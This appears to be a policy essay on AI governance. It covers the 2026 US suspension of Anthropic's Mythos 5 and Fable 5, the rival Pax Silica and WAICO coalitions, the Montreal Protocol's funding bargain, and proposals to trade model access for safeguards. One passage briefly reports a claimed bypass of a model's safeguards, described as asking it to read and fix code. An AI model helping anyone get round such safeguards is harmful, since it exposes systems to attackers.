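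That argument is convincing for a few capabilities, such as designing pathogens. It is weaker when the same skill is also useful for defence, because a country without it can't find and fix flaws in its own systems. The argument also depends on whoever withholds the technology doing so on everyone's behalf, but in June 2026 the US government withheld two models from foreigners only.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

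Anthropic first released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April to a limited group so that its members could repair their own systems. By early June, after weeks of negotiation, it had offered the EU access. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains.

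The two sides gave different reasons for the order. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it understood the concern to be about Fable. It says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check either account.

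On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 18 days offline. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW.

The suspension alarmed allies more than its length would suggest. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, calling it "another wake-up call". Some 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 national AI projects. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, expects the cutoff to strengthen such plans, and compares it with the lasting distrust of American technology that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance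 leaks.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as a step towards a system in which different countries get different versions of the same American model. That prediction extrapolates a long way from one short episode. But the order showed that Washington would restrict a commercial model already on sale, whereas its earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other inputs.

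The ban also complicated safety work. It covered foreign AI safety institutes, so some of the people best placed to check whether the models were dangerous could no longer do so. It gave foreign governments a reason to ask for guaranteed access before accepting any new safety duty. Anthropic could not give that guarantee alone, since the US government could quickly override it.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

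The United States and China each lead a coalition that promises members better access to AI. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new international body headquartered in Shanghai.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 24 by June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina | 29 at the signing on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia; 38 later |
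| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | A treaty, which China ratified on 6 November |
| Decisions | By agreement among governments, in working groups | A council, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote |
| What it offers | Trusted supply chains, partnerships on technology and a small fund | Wider access to AI, common technical standards and support for open-source models |
| Limits on frontier models | None | None |

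Ten Pax Silica governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and set up working groups on innovation, the use of AI, supply chains and security.

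The money is modest so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system in Panama to speed chips and minerals through ports. Participants in a Brookings discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarise questioned what Pax Silica, the American coalition, had to offer without a public plan. They also said that many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they could rely on American models after the hold on Fable 5.

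WAICO is more formal. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the organization will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its aims. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Klerk, a Russian business site, gives a later total of 38. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved the agreement in November.

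Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that WAICO's council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members are present, which could cause problems at first. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, so one government could not block a decision as Russia blocked the autonomous weapons talks. WAICO could therefore become an effective place to set standards, though the published accounts describe no duties for companies that build frontier models.

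The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 country or EU member has signed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said that few African countries were taking part, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten among the founders. Their claim that China has so far helped other countries mostly by publishing models, which governments can download without joining an organization, is better supported.

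The two coalitions are only partly divided. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, helped found WAICO in July and signed the Call for Control in September. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

Competition between American and Chinese suppliers helps countries get cheap AI but makes it harder to attach safety conditions to it. If the United States offered a model in return for strict safeguards, a government could instead take a Chinese open-weight model without them. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone faced less of this problem because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

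### How the ozone treaty won over India and China

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little could delay their obligations by ten years. India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, did not join. Both used very little per person, but hundreds of millions of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator. If those people had bought cheap models that used CFCs, they would have undone much of the other countries' cuts.

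China and India argued that industrialised countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay for the remedy. China called for an international fund in 1989. India also wanted access to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, for which a few Western companies held important patents. Its environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, insisted on linking India's obligations to the delivery of money and technology.

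The members set up a working group on funding in 1989, a year before they had to decide. The White House almost wrecked the plan in May 1990 by opposing a new fund, mainly because it feared that developing countries would ask for a much larger one on climate. It dropped its opposition in June after pressure from allies, Congress and American industry.

That month in London, the members agreed on a package:

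- **Money:** $160 million for 1991 to 1993, rising by $40 million each if India and China joined, to $240 million. The fund would cover the extra cost of changing over, such as refitting a refrigerator factory.
- **Control:** a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority that included most of each group.
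- **Technology:** members would take every practicable step to transfer substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions".
- **Duties:** industrialised countries would stop using CFCs by 2000 instead of halving their use, and developing countries would follow ten years later.
- **The link:** developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology. A country that did not get enough of either could notify the secretariat, and the members would then decide what to do before treating it as in breach.

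Gandhi had wanted something closer to an automatic release from the obligations. The wording gave India a way to complain but did not excuse it from them in advance. To ease American fears about climate, the members also wrote that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Trade restrictions probably influenced them as well as money. Members could no longer import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries either, so staying out would have meant losing both suppliers and customers. But the two governments had held out for three years, and the fund had an extra $80 million available for them, so the evidence for a bargain is unusually good.

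The binding duties worked. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by 2010, and donors have put more than $4 billion into the fund. In a serious lapse after 2012, emissions of one CFC rose, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

The fund was better at paying for equipment than at obtaining know-how. One foreign patent holder reportedly quoted an Indian manufacturer about $25 million for the technology behind a common substitute, several times what Indian companies considered fair. The manufacturer developed its own process instead.

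### Three effects on binding agreements

**Countries without the technology can withhold consent.** India and China refused to join the ozone treaty until there was a fund to help developing countries comply. Developing countries are doing something similar over pathogens, and countries with large forests resisted a forest treaty while donors refused to compensate them. Refusal works only if the treaty would be much less effective without the country that refuses. India and China could have undone everyone else's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. A small country with no AI developers could stay out of an AI treaty without weakening it much.

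The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception to this pattern, since 193 states have joined it despite a dispute over export controls. During the talks, developing countries objected to the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western governments that coordinate export controls on chemicals. In August 1992, its members promised to review their controls on countries that complied with the treaty. The group still exists, and developing countries still object to it. One likely reason so many states joined anyway is that the United States and Russia had to destroy their chemical weapons, so the treaty required more of the countries with these weapons than of the rest.

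**Countries with the technology fear losing their lead.** Congress cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946 for this reason, and the US chip rule of November 2026 reflects a similar concern about China. This fear can also stop a treaty late in negotiations. In 1994, members of the Biological Weapons Convention told a group to negotiate binding measures, including inspections. In July 2001, the United States rejected the group's draft, saying that inspectors might learn companies' secrets and that the text could weaken export controls.

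But a technological lead can also make a country more supportive of binding rules. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 it said it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Restricting CFCs helped the companies that were ahead in developing substitutes. Frontier developers might similarly welcome a duty to test models if they already test theirs and smaller rivals do not. They have much less to gain from a limit on capability, since customers pay them for it.

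**Governments disagree about whether safeguards or sharing should come first.** The side that moves first has to trust the other to follow. In 1945 the three countries with atomic knowledge wanted enforceable safeguards before they would share industrial methods, and in the pandemic talks developing countries want a company to sign an agreement before they give it a sample. The ozone negotiators in London spread the steps over time, with funding to start in 1991, nine years before industrialised countries had to stop using CFCs and 19 years before developing countries did.

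Countries are sometimes willing to meet a commitment before they receive the technology promised in return. The United States promised Ukraine a nuclear research facility in exchange for its highly enriched uranium, and Ukraine gave up the last of the uranium years before the facility in Kharkiv was ready. This was easier than trusting 190 governments at once, because Ukraine was dealing with a single partner whose goodwill it wanted for other reasons.

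### What an access bargain for AI could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, divides what countries could share into three categories: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and a portion of the financial proceeds. Several ways of sharing resources and access are under discussion, along with help in testing models.

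Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool hardware and expertise. Its examples include the EU's AI plan, a Brazilian programme supporting 100 joint projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that builds models in local languages and charges in local currency. Such coalitions would reduce dependence on the United States and China, but would not by themselves create safety duties, because nobody asks participants to accept any in return.

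A supplier that rents out computing power from its own data centres could require safeguards and stop the service if the customer broke the rules. It would have less control over chips it had sold outright. But the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model, and the supplier would have to look at what customers do to tell the two apart. This risk seems manageable for the small amounts that most countries are asking for, since a thousand more GPUs for African universities would not produce a frontier model.

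**Evaluation capacity.** Helping other countries to test models looks cheaper and safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares types of safety research by how much they might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It rates research on verification and shared protocols among the more suitable areas for cooperation. Methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities are riskier to share, since an attacker could use them too.

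Testers also need access to models, and evaluation capacity is worth much less to a country without a promise of that access. The June directive cut off foreign safety institutes along with everyone else, so trained evaluators in Nairobi or Brussels could not have tested those two models.

**Model access in return for safeguards.** At the G7 summit in Évian, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the most capable systems. Companies already run smaller versions. OpenAI, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, check who users are, monitor what they do and can withdraw access. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes a legal counterpart in a November 2026 paper, summarised by Biometric Update. A developer whose model combines serious hacking ability with foreseeable exposure would have to notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce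 the risks, and give different users different levels of access. Other models would be exempt from these extra duties, which should spare smaller developers.

Providing access to a model online addresses much of the objection about spreading a dual-use technology, because the developer keeps the parameters. India could keep the plutonium from its Canadian reactor, but a customer who loses online access keeps only the model's past answers. The same control also lets the supplier withdraw access easily. European officials learned this in June, and no company's terms of service would reassure them now.

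A government could make its offer of access more reliable by limiting its own power to withdraw it. The United States might promise partners advance notice of any suspension, the evidence behind it and a quick review, except in emergencies. In return, partners would protect the model against theft, screen users and report incidents. A further term, modelled on the London amendments, could let a partner ask for relief from its duties if the promised access stopped. Anthropic has asked for a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process for blocking unsafe models, so at least one supplier might support part of this arrangement. The Trump administration would be harder to convince, since it freely used its power to withdraw access in 2026 and rejects global governance of AI.

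The offer also loses value as rivals catch up. CEPA, an American think tank, expects Chinese systems, many with fewer safeguards, to match Fable 5 within months. If that is right, partners would be accepting lasting duties in return for a temporary advantage. A few months can still matter a great deal to defenders, who could repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. After that, the supplier would need to keep offering newer models to make the agreement worthwhile for partners.

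China would have to take part for such conditions to spread very far. Its developers have so far had little to bargain with, because they gave their best models away. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that commercial pressure was moving these developers towards staged releases and a mix of open and closed models. A Chinese company that keeps its strongest model on its own computers can set conditions for using it, as American companies do, and the two governments could then at least compare the conditions customers must meet.
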